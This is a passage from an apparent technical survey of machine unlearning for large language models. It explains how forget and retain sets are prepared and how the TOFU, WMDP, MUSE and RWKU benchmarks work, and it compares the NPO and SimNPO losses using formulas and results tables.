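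A broader retain set requires more questions and more labels. *GRACE* automates some of this work by selecting forget and retain examples according to their gradients. Earlier approaches needed either existing forget and retain sets or data with enough structure to identify neighbouring examples. Gradient selection needs neither, but it requires computing gradients for the candidate examples before unlearning begins.

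The evidence conflicts on how much retained data is enough. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) tested unlearning on science questions and concluded that existing methods do not work well when retained data is limited, and that data from unrelated subjects is not an adequate substitute. It also notes that the most useful data can be the hardest to get, for instance when a request concerns private information or a rare hidden behaviour planted by an attacker.

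In *RA²* (2026), by contrast, cutting the retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (56.6% with 500 and 56.0% with 25). The 25 passages were repeated more often to keep the number of training examples the same. Accuracy was lowest with 250 passages, at 52.9%, which looks more like noise than a trend. Scores on material close to the forget set rose in some cases and fell in others. A handful of general passages may be enough to protect general ability, but the results are weak evidence about whether they protect knowledge close to the forget set, which was the main worry in the 2024 study.

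### Writing and sizing the forget set

A request to forget a person comes without a forget set, so *Opt-Out* extracts information about the target from Wikipedia and uses GPT-4o to turn it into a forget set that covers as much of that knowledge as possible. Eldan and Russinovich's million tokens of synthetic discussion served a similar purpose. Both approaches use calls to a model that can handle the topic to do work that might otherwise require a subject expert. There can still be gaps, as the Hogwarts leak suggests, and probably only someone who knows the subject would notice them.

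Krishnan and colleagues also suggest counting how often each fact occurs in the training corpus before unlearning. They used OLMo-7B, a model with a public corpus, and counted how often two linked names, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. Models forgot rare facts faster and more completely than common ones. In their smallest synthetic model, unlearning lowered accuracy on questions about the target people below 20%, both for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training and for the others. But the model still completed the frequent biographies about 20 percentage points better than the rest.

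An engineer could use such counts to identify which facts need more examples or more training. Counting requires a searchable copy of the corpus, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

### Marking tokens and weights

Plain gradient ascent acts on every token in the forget set, including the "grew up in" of Venn's sentence. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, used two assistant models to find the tokens worth forgetting. In the main version, they trained one assistant on all the data and the other on the retain set alone, and selected a token when

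|p₁ − p₂| > γ

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two assistants give it and γ is a threshold. The first assistant might give "Skerrow" a probability of 0.9 and the second one in a million, so the method selects it. Both would expect "in" after "grew up", so the method leaves it alone. The forget loss also covers tokens next to a selected one, in order to remove the whole phrase.

An assistant trained only on the retain set is a small retrained model, and unlearning is supposed to make retraining unnecessary. The amount of extra computation depends on how small the assistants can be. Wan and colleagues tried fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights and also n-gram models, which count short runs of words and take up about 20 megabytes. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the retained-knowledge score was 0.20 with n-grams, 0.19 with the large assistants and 0.17 for gradient ascent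 with an ordinary retain term. The original model scored 0.55. The improvement over gradient ascent was small, but the n-gram version needed little extra computation. On TOFU's retained authors, the three unlearning methods scored 0.44, 0.48 and 0.39, in the same order. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the added training in their limitations section but do not quantify it there. They also had to search for the threshold.

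Some methods weight tokens without an assistant model. WGA (weighted gradient ascent), for example, bases each token's weight on the model's own probability for it. *Learning What to Forget* compares WGA with other methods on TOFU, using a Llama model of about a billion parameters. WGA cut a score for how easily the forgotten text could be extracted from 0.727 to 0.076, while the score for retained text stayed at about 0.74. Unweighted ascent with a retain term cut the extraction score only to 0.178, and the score for retained text fell to 0.620.

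A weight mask applies the same idea to the model by marking the weights that unlearning may change. The usual method computes the gradient of the forget loss once, before training, and selects only the weights where it is largest in magnitude. If the gradients for three weights are 0.9, 0.02 and −0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the first and third may change while the second stays frozen. This is meant to protect weights that matter little for the target but a lot for everything else. The calculation takes roughly one pass over the forget set, and at one bit per weight the mask for a model with 7 billion weights occupies about 0.9 gigabytes. The method needs no labels beyond the forget set, but it adds a threshold to choose, and a weight can matter to both the target and other knowledge.

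### Searching for settings

Tuning settings such as these takes a lot of computation, which often goes unreported. Mekala and colleagues tried three learning rates, four values of β and three weights for the retain loss, or 36 combinations for each preference-based method. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms Yao and colleagues' finding that the loss is a poor guide to performance. In the new runs, the loss moved steadily in one direction while test performance first improved and then got worse, so researchers have to train a model with each setting and test it to find out whether the setting works.

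They found that seven tuning runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 4.8 GPU-hours for gradient ascent with a retain term, and 8.4 for negative preference optimization (NPO), which compares the model with its original version. The best settings often failed to transfer to a new model or data set, so the search had to be repeated.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to merge models instead of training more of them. Their EfficientSoup method trains two models that differ only in their random seed, then looks for a good weighted average of the original model and these two. Each step tests a mixture and narrows the range of proportions, much like a binary search. The score is

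100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

where F measures how easily forgotten text can be extracted and R does the same for retained text, so zero is ideal. Six to eight mixtures were enough. For ascent on the 8-billion-weight model, the cost fell from 4.8 GPU-hours to 1.5, and overall quality rose by 15%. Across benchmarks the search became 2.4 to 3.3 times cheaper.

Almost all of the remaining 1.5 hours went on the two training runs, so merging does reduce the work. But the search then depends on a test set that covers both what the model should forget and what it should retain. TOFU includes one, but someone would have to write one for a real request. When Yang and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten material, forgetting was about as durable in merged models as in tuned ones.

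### Doing without the retain set

Some researchers have tried to drop the retain set altogether. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, argue that it may be unavailable and that training on it can blur the line between what should go and what should stay. Their method, FLAT, also avoids keeping the original model on hand for comparison. It pairs each unwanted answer with a template answer, usually "I don't know", and pushes the two apart. In one version the loss is

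½ tanh(P_f) − ½ tanh(P_e)

where P_f is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of the unwanted answer and P_e is the same for the template. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 at P = 0 to about 0.76 at P = 1. The loss can therefore never fall below about −0.38, whereas gradient ascent has no such floor.

On TOFU, FLAT left the model utility of Llama 2 7B at 0.64, about where it started, and its forget quality of 0.054 equalled that of refusal training with a retain set. Its results on other tests were weaker. In a Harry Potter test on OPT-2.7B, Wang and colleagues measured how far each model's continuations were from those of a model trained without the book. The best version of FLAT reduced this gap only from 1.53 to 1.32, while plain gradient ascent overshot and widened it to 2.73. On the BBC news articles, one version of FLAT cut verbatim recall from 58.4 to 1.7, but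 knowledge of the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 31.8. Another version eliminated both the verbatim recall and the retained knowledge.

When FLAT uses a stock refusal as its template, engineers don't have to collect retained data for training. They would still need such data to detect damage like that in the news test. On TOFU, using ordinary answers as templates preserved more of the retained material, but refusals gave better forgetting. The main text of the paper reports no training times.

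Smoothed gradient ascent reintroduces much of the preparation in another form. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, describe it as requiring only forget data and generated "normal" data. On TOFU, however, they took the normal examples from the retain set, using a separate embedding model to find the closest matches, and used refusals when nothing was close enough. For Harry Potter and the news articles, they generated the normal examples with GPT-4o mini.

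With K − 1 normal examples for each forget example, the method assigns these training weights:

forget example: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)

each normal example: −r/K

A negative weight means forgetting and a positive one means learning. The setting r is called the smoothing rate, and at r = 0 the method is plain ascent. With K = 5 and r = −4, the forget example gets −4.2 and each normal example gets +0.8. This rate raised forget quality on OPT-2.7B from 0.05 to 0.40, but on Llama 2 7B none of the nine rates Pang and colleagues tried beat plain ascent on this measure. They derive a formula for the best rate, but its value changes as the model trains, so they fixed r at the start and compared results. The forget set had only 40 questions, which makes the gains on OPT less certain.

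A smaller forget set can also shorten training. UPCORE, which *GRACE* describes, selects a core subset of the forget examples. Engineers must still assemble the full set first, however, and a single training run already takes little compute compared with the search for settings. Such a subset would help most when they have to repeat the training many times.

Wang and colleagues list which of nine methods need retain data or a reference model. The table below adds the replacement answers, helper models and settings that the other methods need.

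| Method | Retain data for training | Replacement answers | Other models | Further preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | None | None | Unseen text to set a stopping point |
| LLMU (Yao and colleagues) | Normal data in a matching format | Random answers | Original model | Weights for three losses |
| "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich | None | A generic label for every token | Reinforced model, GPT-4 | Dictionary of about 1,500 terms |
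| Refusal training, as run by Mekala and colleagues | Yes | One stock refusal | Original model | Search for settings |
| AltPO, Mekala and colleagues | Yes | Five per question | Original model, which also writes the answers | Search for settings |
| Selective unlearning, Wan and colleagues | Yes | None | Two assistants, n-gram or neural | Search for a threshold |
| Weight mask | As in the method it is added to | As in that method | As in that method | One gradient pass and a threshold |
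| Smoothed gradient ascent, Pang and colleagues | On TOFU, as the source of normal examples | Several normal examples per forget example | Embedding model or GPT-4o mini | Search for a smoothing rate |
| FLAT, Wang and colleagues | None | One template answer per example | None | Choice of loss version |
| EfficientSoup, Yang and colleagues | As in the method it merges | As in that method | Original model and two unlearned ones | Test set for forgetting and retention |

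## The benchmarks that made methods comparable (2024)

Until 2024, each team measured forgetting in its own way. Jang and colleagues measured how much of 32 memorized passages a model could still reproduce, Yao and colleagues counted harmful answers, and Eldan and Russinovich scored replies to 300 prompts about Harry Potter. Their models and forget sets differed too, so nobody could tell whether one method worked better than another or had just been tested on an easier task. The teams also had no retrained model to show how far a score should have fallen.

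Researchers had a stricter test for unlearning in image classifiers. The guidelines for a 2023 competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, so that judges could compare the outputs of unlearned and retrained copies. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) considered this infeasible for LLMs and designed a benchmark, *TOFU*, that needs only one retrained model. It appeared in January, and three more benchmarks followed by July: WMDP for hazardous knowledge, RWKU for facts about famous people, and MUSE for news and books.

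### TOFU's invented authors

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 per author. No model's main training run can have included these authors, so researchers first fine-tune a model on all the pairs. They then produce a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of the same base model without the forget set.

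GPT-4 wrote the pairs. In a trial with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore specified details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from a catalogue of real books.

The benchmark has three forget sets, which contain 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, give these as 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 pairs. The other authors form the retain set. An unlearning method's computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, so the first methods tested used at most one retained example for each example to forget.

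The central measure is the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to false and true answers:

truth ratio = (average of P(false answer)^(1/length) over five false answers) / P(true answer)^(1/length)

Length is counted in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so a four-token answer with a probability of 0.1296 counts as 0.6. The true answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually likely.

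One TOFU question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The true answer is historical fiction, and one of the false ones is romance. If the true answer scores 0.6 before unlearning and the false ones average 0.12, the truth ratio is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2. If the scores afterwards are 0.3 and 0.24, the ratio is 0.8, and the model scores the true answer only slightly higher than the average false one. A model never trained on Montenegro might also have a ratio of 0.8, or it might have a ratio of 1.3 because it associates her name with romance. The right value therefore depends on the retrained model's scores on the same questions.

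Maini and colleagues compare the two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, F(x) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retrained(x)|

If 30 of 40 questions have a ratio below 0.5 in the unlearned model, but only 10 of 40 do in the retrained one, the gap at that point is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With n questions, the formula in their appendix works out as

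p = 2 exp(−nD²)

Forget quality is this p-value. If 0.5 is the largest gap, forget quality is about 0.00009, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a score of 0.40 with 40 questions, but about two in ten million with 400. Maini and colleagues also ran the test on a base Llama 2 that had not been trained on any of the authors. It scored 0.165 on the smallest forget set but 0.030 and 0.003 on the larger ones, below the threshold, probably because the retrained models had learned the style of TOFU's answers from data about the other authors. Forget quality measures resemblance to a particular retrained model, so a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors can still fail.

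A broken model can also pass, because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. Maini and colleagues therefore pair forget quality with model utility, which covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. For each, they measure the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) and ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

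### The first TOFU results

Maini and colleagues tested four methods on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5: gradient ascent alone, ascent with cross-entropy on the retain set, ascent with KL divergence on the retain set, and training on "I don't know" answers. None of them succeeded. When the models had to forget two authors, their utility held up, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. Doubling the training from five passes to ten still did not get Phi-1.5 over the threshold. The methods may have failed partly because forty questions in batches of 32 allow only about six updates in five passes.

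With more authors to forget, some runs reached high forget quality, but model utility fell sharply. Some models produced gibberish after two passes. When asked about one author's plans, a Llama model generated "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". In one run with a retain term, the damage was worst for the other invented authors, milder for real authors and slight for world facts.

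Later researchers could compare their results with these. Mekala and colleagues' success on the largest forget set was clearly an advance because they used the same data, base model and score.

### WMDP and hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, which invented biographies represent poorly. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are proxies because publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would itself be hazardous. Specialists wrote them about knowledge that precedes, borders on or is a component of the dangerous material, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

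Li and colleagues checked the proxies against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the choice of proxies, though the withheld questions came from the same writing process and also tested recall, not the ability to carry out a plan.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. On 1,273 questions, a model that guesses would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 19 cases out of 20. Researchers try to bring the WMDP score down to this level without lowering the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test.

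WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because the hazardous knowledge comes from the main training run and nobody has repeated that run without it. Chance accuracy, 25%, is therefore only a substitute for the score such a model would get. A model trained without the hazardous papers might still score above 25% by using ordinary biology to rule out options, in which case a score of 25% would mean that unlearning had removed too much knowledge.

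The first results used an early version of the benchmark, which had 4,157 questions. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored 65.5% on biology before unlearning. Yao and colleagues' three-loss method lowered this only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and a conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00. SCRUB, first developed for classifiers, lowered biology to 45.2% and MMLU to 53.7%. Li and colleagues' own method, later named RMU, came much closer to chance.

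WMDP requires methods to learn what to forget from documents, without training on its questions. It therefore tests whether forgetting spreads from a set of papers to their subject, which is one reason the choice of documents matters so much.

### MUSE's six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) set out six criteria to cover the different things people want from unlearning. The owner of the data wants the model not to repeat the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. Owners' priorities vary. A publisher might care more about copied sentences than about facts, and a patient might not want anyone to know that a hospital's model was trained on their records. The company running the model wants it to keep its other knowledge and to cope with large forget sets and successive unlearning requests.

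MUSE has two collections of text, one of news and one of books. The news collection consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, which Llama 2 7B cannot have seen in its main training run. In the book collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki about them. As with TOFU, researchers fine-tune one model on all the text and another, the retrained model, on the retain set only.

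Lee and colleagues test verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and using ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. They test knowledge with questions that GPT-4 wrote from the texts. They test privacy leakage with a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out from a model's predictions whether a passage was in its training data. The attack looks at the least likely tokens in each passage, because a model usually assigns very low probabilities to fewer tokens in text it has trained on.

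The result of the attack is an AUC, which here is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen passage. At 0.5 the attacker learns nothing. Privacy leakage compares this figure with the retrained model's:

privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.01 would score −98%, because the forgotten articles still look like training data. An AUC of 0.9 would score +91%. The articles would look less like training data than text the model was never trained on, which also identifies them. Lee and colleagues accept scores from −5% to 5%.

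They tested eight methods. The table shows the news results for the original model, the retrained model and five of the methods, with ROUGE-L scores out of 100.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Privacy leakage (%) | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
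| Ascent with cross-entropy on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Ascent with KL divergence on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method, without the dictionary | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent alone came closest to the privacy target, but the resulting model could no longer answer any of the questions. Adding a cross-entropy term preserved about half of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, but made the forgotten articles stand out as unusually unfamiliar to the model. Adding a KL divergence term instead preserved more, but an attacker could still recognize the articles almost as easily as before unlearning. Task vectors, which subtract the weight changes from extra training on the forget set, had almost no effect. The last row tests only the reinforced-model part of Eldan and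 Russinovich's method, so it is weak evidence about the full version.

Results on the books were no better. Ascent with KL divergence reduced verbatim memory from 99.8 to 16.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, but knowledge from the fan wiki fell from 66.9 to 37.2.

Lee and colleagues then enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million tokens to 3.3 million. The more text they removed, the less the models knew about the retained articles. Damage also grew when they split the larger set into four requests and unlearned them in turn. Jang and colleagues had seen almost no harm from four requests in a row, but each of MUSE's requests was about 125 times as large.

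### RWKU and facts from real training

TOFU and MUSE test whether a model can forget knowledge that researchers have just added by fine-tuning. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, about whom language models already know a lot. It has 13,131 test items on the people to forget and 11,379 on related knowledge. After forgetting Stephen King, for example, a model should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

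The items include ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as role play or a question in another language. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could answer before unlearning. They supply no text to forget or retain, arguing that one fact may come from many documents that nobody can track down, and that reusing private text for unlearning could leak it again. In their experiments, the forget set was text that the model itself generated about the person.

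The next table gives averages for Llama 3 8B over 100 people, each forgotten separately. Scores measure overlap with the true answer, so they should be low in the first three columns and high in the last.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
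| Gradient ascent on the model's own text | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.7 | 68.1 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

Telling the model to act as if it had forgotten the person produced the lowest scores. This changes no weights, so low scores here are not evidence of removal. Refusal training showed the same problem, since the model declined most questions but still filled in most blanks. Krishnan and colleagues later saw this pattern with invented biographies.

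Gradient ascent on text the model wrote about the target removed about as much knowledge as ascent on Wikipedia pages, and did less damage to related knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the pages contain a lot of irrelevant material. The model's own text can therefore help people who don't have access to the training corpus, but only if the model can describe the target. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove several people at once, gradient ascent began to wreck the model at 30 people.

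Maini and colleagues had avoided famous people because they expected erasure requests to come from private individuals who appear in a handful of documents, and because they doubted that forgetting a former president has a clear meaning. Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts are easier to forget, which suggests that RWKU is the harder test. Neither benchmark covers requests from little-known people whose details a model learned in its main training run, though these may be the most common kind.

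### What the benchmarks supply

The benchmarks differ most in how much of the preparation they have already done.

| Benchmark | Forget set | Retain set | Replacement answers | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | The exact pairs the model learned | The other authors | 100 versions of "I don't know" | Cheap to make |
| WMDP | Biology papers and GitHub text, nothing for chemistry | Text on related subjects | None | None |
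| MUSE | The exact articles or novels | Other articles or fan-wiki pages | None | Cheap to make |
| RWKU | None, only a name and short description | None | None | None |

TOFU and MUSE results therefore show how a method performs when it is given a perfect forget set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is a major part of the real problem, and that a suitable retain set is just as hard to find. To score the removal of Orla Venn as TOFU does, an engineer would also need questions about her and, for each question, a paraphrase of the true answer and five believable false ones, which comes to 2,400 extra answers for 400 questions.

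WMDP illustrates how an imperfect forget set can affect results. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), its biology forget set consists of papers that the question writers had used, while the cybersecurity text came from a keyword search of GitHub. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether at least one fairly long word from each correct answer appeared anywhere in these texts. It did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method may therefore score badly on cybersecurity because it was given the wrong documents.

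Retain sets raise a different problem, since TOFU lets methods train on the same retained authors that later count towards model utility. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) sets aside 400 retained pairs for testing, on the grounds that nobody could go through all the retained data in practice. MUSE has separate retained texts for training and scoring. WMDP comes with retain sets on biology and computing, but Li and colleagues got better results with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used Wikitext in November 2026.

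Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, name TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three benchmarks that dominate the field. RWKU, which leaves all the preparation to the method, is not among them. Ready-made data is convenient and isolates the update, which is quick. At the speed Lee and colleagues report, ten passes over MUSE's news forget set with a KL term would take about 15 minutes on eight GPUs. But they also used the retrained model, which an engineer would not have outside a benchmark, to decide when to stop. They ended each run once the unlearned model's knowledge of the retained articles fell below the retrained model's level.

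## Bounded losses and changes to internal representations (2024–2025)

Adding a retain term to gradient ascent slowed the damage to the model but did not change the forget loss. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) traced the damage to that loss and proposed a replacement, NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets.

When a Llama 2 7B model was trained with plain gradient ascent, its forget quality on TOFU rose briefly and then dropped, while its model utility fell quickly to zero. This pattern has been called catastrophic collapse.

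### Why ascent does not slow down

Gradient ascent minimizes log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted answer. This loss has no lower bound, so training has no minimum to converge to.

The gradient does not shrink either. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simple classifier that scores each possible word by a weighted sum of the inputs x. For the weights belonging to the unwanted word, the gradient of log p is

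(1 − p) x

When the model gives "Skerrow" a probability of 0.9, the factor 1 − p is 0.1. Once the probability has dropped to one in a million, the factor is almost exactly 1. Gradient ascent therefore pushes about ten times as hard on a word the model has forgotten as on one it still predicts with high probability, and it continues to do so for as long as training runs.

Zhang and colleagues proved a result about the speed of this drift for logistic regression, a model that chooses between two labels. They assume that the forget set has no more examples than the model has weights, that the examples are linearly independent and nearly at right angles to one another, and that the inputs and starting weights have bounded size. The learning rate for NPO must be at most 1. Let D be the change in the model's raw scores on the forget set after t steps, η the learning rate and n the number of forget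 examples. Up to constants,

ascent: D grows like ηt / √n

NPO: D grows like √n log(1 + ηt / n)

Under gradient ascent, doubling the number of steps doubles the drift. Under negative preference optimization (NPO), drift grows exponentially more slowly, and once the number of steps is large, doubling the steps adds only a fixed amount.

A language model does not meet these conditions, because its outputs are not a linear function of its weights and 20 questions about one author are unlikely to be close to orthogonal. But the TOFU runs followed a similar pattern. The KL divergence from the original model on the forget set grew rapidly under gradient ascent, while under NPO it levelled off after several passes.

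### Dropping the preferred answer

NPO and the loss that Mekala and colleagues later used for AltPO both come from direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers normally apply DPO to pairs of answers that people have compared, where a is the preferred answer and f is the rejected one.

An unlearning request supplies f, the answer to forget, but no a. Mekala and colleagues filled the gap with generated alternatives, whereas Zhang and colleagues simply removed the term for a, β log [p(a) / p₀(a)], from the loss. With r = p(f) / p₀(f), the answer's current probability divided by its original one, what remains is

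NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The second form follows because σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). As r approaches zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the expression would be 2 log r, which is the gradient ascent loss apart from constants.

The gradient of the NPO loss is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

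At β = 0.1, W is 1 before training starts, when r = 1. It falls to about 0.89 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.18 at r = 10⁻¹⁰. The weight for ascent is always 1. Because r compares the probabilities of whole answers, a 50-token answer reaches r = 10⁻¹⁰ when each token's probability falls by about 37%. As β approaches 0, the NPO gradient converges to that of ascent.

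NPO needs no replacement answers, but it does need the original model's probability for every answer in the forget set. Engineers can compute these probabilities once and store them.

### NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over five runs. When the model had to forget two authors, several methods passed the usual threshold of 0.05 for forget quality, though gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. With ten authors, only versions of NPO passed. With 20 authors, only NPO plus cross-entropy on the retain set both passed and preserved most of the model's utility.

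NPO's forget quality also plateaued. This stability may matter more than its peak value, because it makes the choice of when to stop training less critical.

The methods also produced different answers. In TOFU, Ji-Yeon Park's father is an occupational therapist and Park's mother is a meteorologist. After NPO with a retain term, the model gave their occupations as blacksmith and midwife. After gradient ascent, with or without a retain term, it repeated the fragment "narr". After DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, it also failed to answer questions unrelated to the material it was meant to forget, such as who was the first president of the United States.

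Raising the weight on the retain term improved utility. It also improved forget quality up to a weight of 2, but forget quality fell at a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, which is roughly how a retrained model behaves.

They then enlarged the request to half of TOFU, or 100 authors. With equal weights on the two terms, NPO's forget quality was only about 0.001, better than any other method but still a failure. With a retain weight of 5, forget quality passed 0.05 and model utility stayed above 0.55. A weight of 12 gave a similar result for 90% of the authors. For these larger requests, they measured forget quality only on questions from the standard 20-author forget set, so the scores cover a sample of what the model was meant to forget.

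### SimNPO's objection to the reference model

NPO measures progress by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), three of whom had also worked on NPO, argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that this is the wrong measure.

Suppose a model that had never seen two particular answers would give each a probability of 10⁻⁴. Before unlearning, the actual model had memorized the first answer and gave it a probability near 1, but it had hardly learned the second and gave it 10⁻⁴. When both answers are at 10⁻⁴, NPO with β = 0.1 gives the first a weight of about 0.57 and the second a weight of 1, so it pushes harder on the second answer, which needed no unlearning.

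Fan and colleagues tested this by training a model on only half of a TOFU forget set and then unlearning both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had memorized and 0.47 on the other. Answer length also had an effect in another test, where forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half.

They also criticize how NPO behaves early in training. Every answer starts at r = 1 and so has a weight of 1, which makes NPO's first pass close to plain gradient ascent. Much of the loss of utility occurred in these early passes.

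Deleting p₀ from NPO's weight would turn the method back into ascent. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed a loss from SimPO, a version of DPO with no reference model, which divides an answer's log-probability by its length |y| in tokens:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p)

The full version has a further margin setting, γ, but zero gave the best balance. If q = p^(1/|y|) is the typical probability per token, the weight on the ascent gradient becomes

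(1/|y|) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

With β = 2.5 and the factor 1/|y| left out, the weight is 0.87 at q = 0.9 and 0.006 at q = 0.1. The push therefore almost vanishes once the typical token is unlikely, whatever its original probability was. In the half-memorized test, SimNPO's forget quality was 0.70 on both halves.

The next table compares the two methods on the benchmarks. Both used a retain term, and the MUSE knowledge scores are out of 100.

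| Test | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 authors: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, 10 authors: model utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU, 20 authors: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU, 20 authors: model utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE news: knowledge of forgotten articles | 62.9 | 33.3 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
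| MUSE news: knowledge of retained articles | 54.3 | 53.8 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| MUSE news: privacy leakage (%) | −98.7 | 0.0 | 108.9 | 72.9 |
| MUSE books: knowledge of retained text | 67.0 | 74.5 | 23.7 | 48.3 |

Both methods pass TOFU's test for forgetting, so SimNPO's higher p-values are little evidence that it forgets better. Its advantage is clearer in what it preserved, particularly on the books. On the news articles, neither method came near the privacy target, and NPO nearly eliminated verbatim recall but left most of the knowledge in place.

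Model utility also does not fully reflect the damage. When the forget set covered ten authors, the overlap between the model's answers about the retained authors and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.47 under NPO and to 0.54 under SimNPO. Utility barely changed because it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its lowest components, and those were other scores that had been low from the start.

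SimNPO is sensitive to its settings. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) tested it on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using the default settings of a common software toolkit. After unlearning 20 authors, the model still assigned the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.84, compared with 0.21 after NPO and 0.12 in the retrained model. The default β was 0.7, whereas Fan and colleagues had searched between 2.5 and 5.5 for this task and warned that forget quality drops towards zero when β is too small. The poor result is probably due more to the default β than to the loss itself.

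Fan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods still make the model forget by moving it away from its original state, which reduces some of its ability. They found this loss most evident when removing hazardous knowledge. The following scores are for Zephyr-7B, and guessing would score 25% on the biology questions.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 59 |
| NPO | 26 | 44 |
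| SimNPO | 26 | 48 |
| RMU | 32 | 57 |

NPO and SimNPO reached chance but lost 15 and 11 points of general knowledge. RMU stopped a little above chance and lost only two.

### RMU and the model's activations

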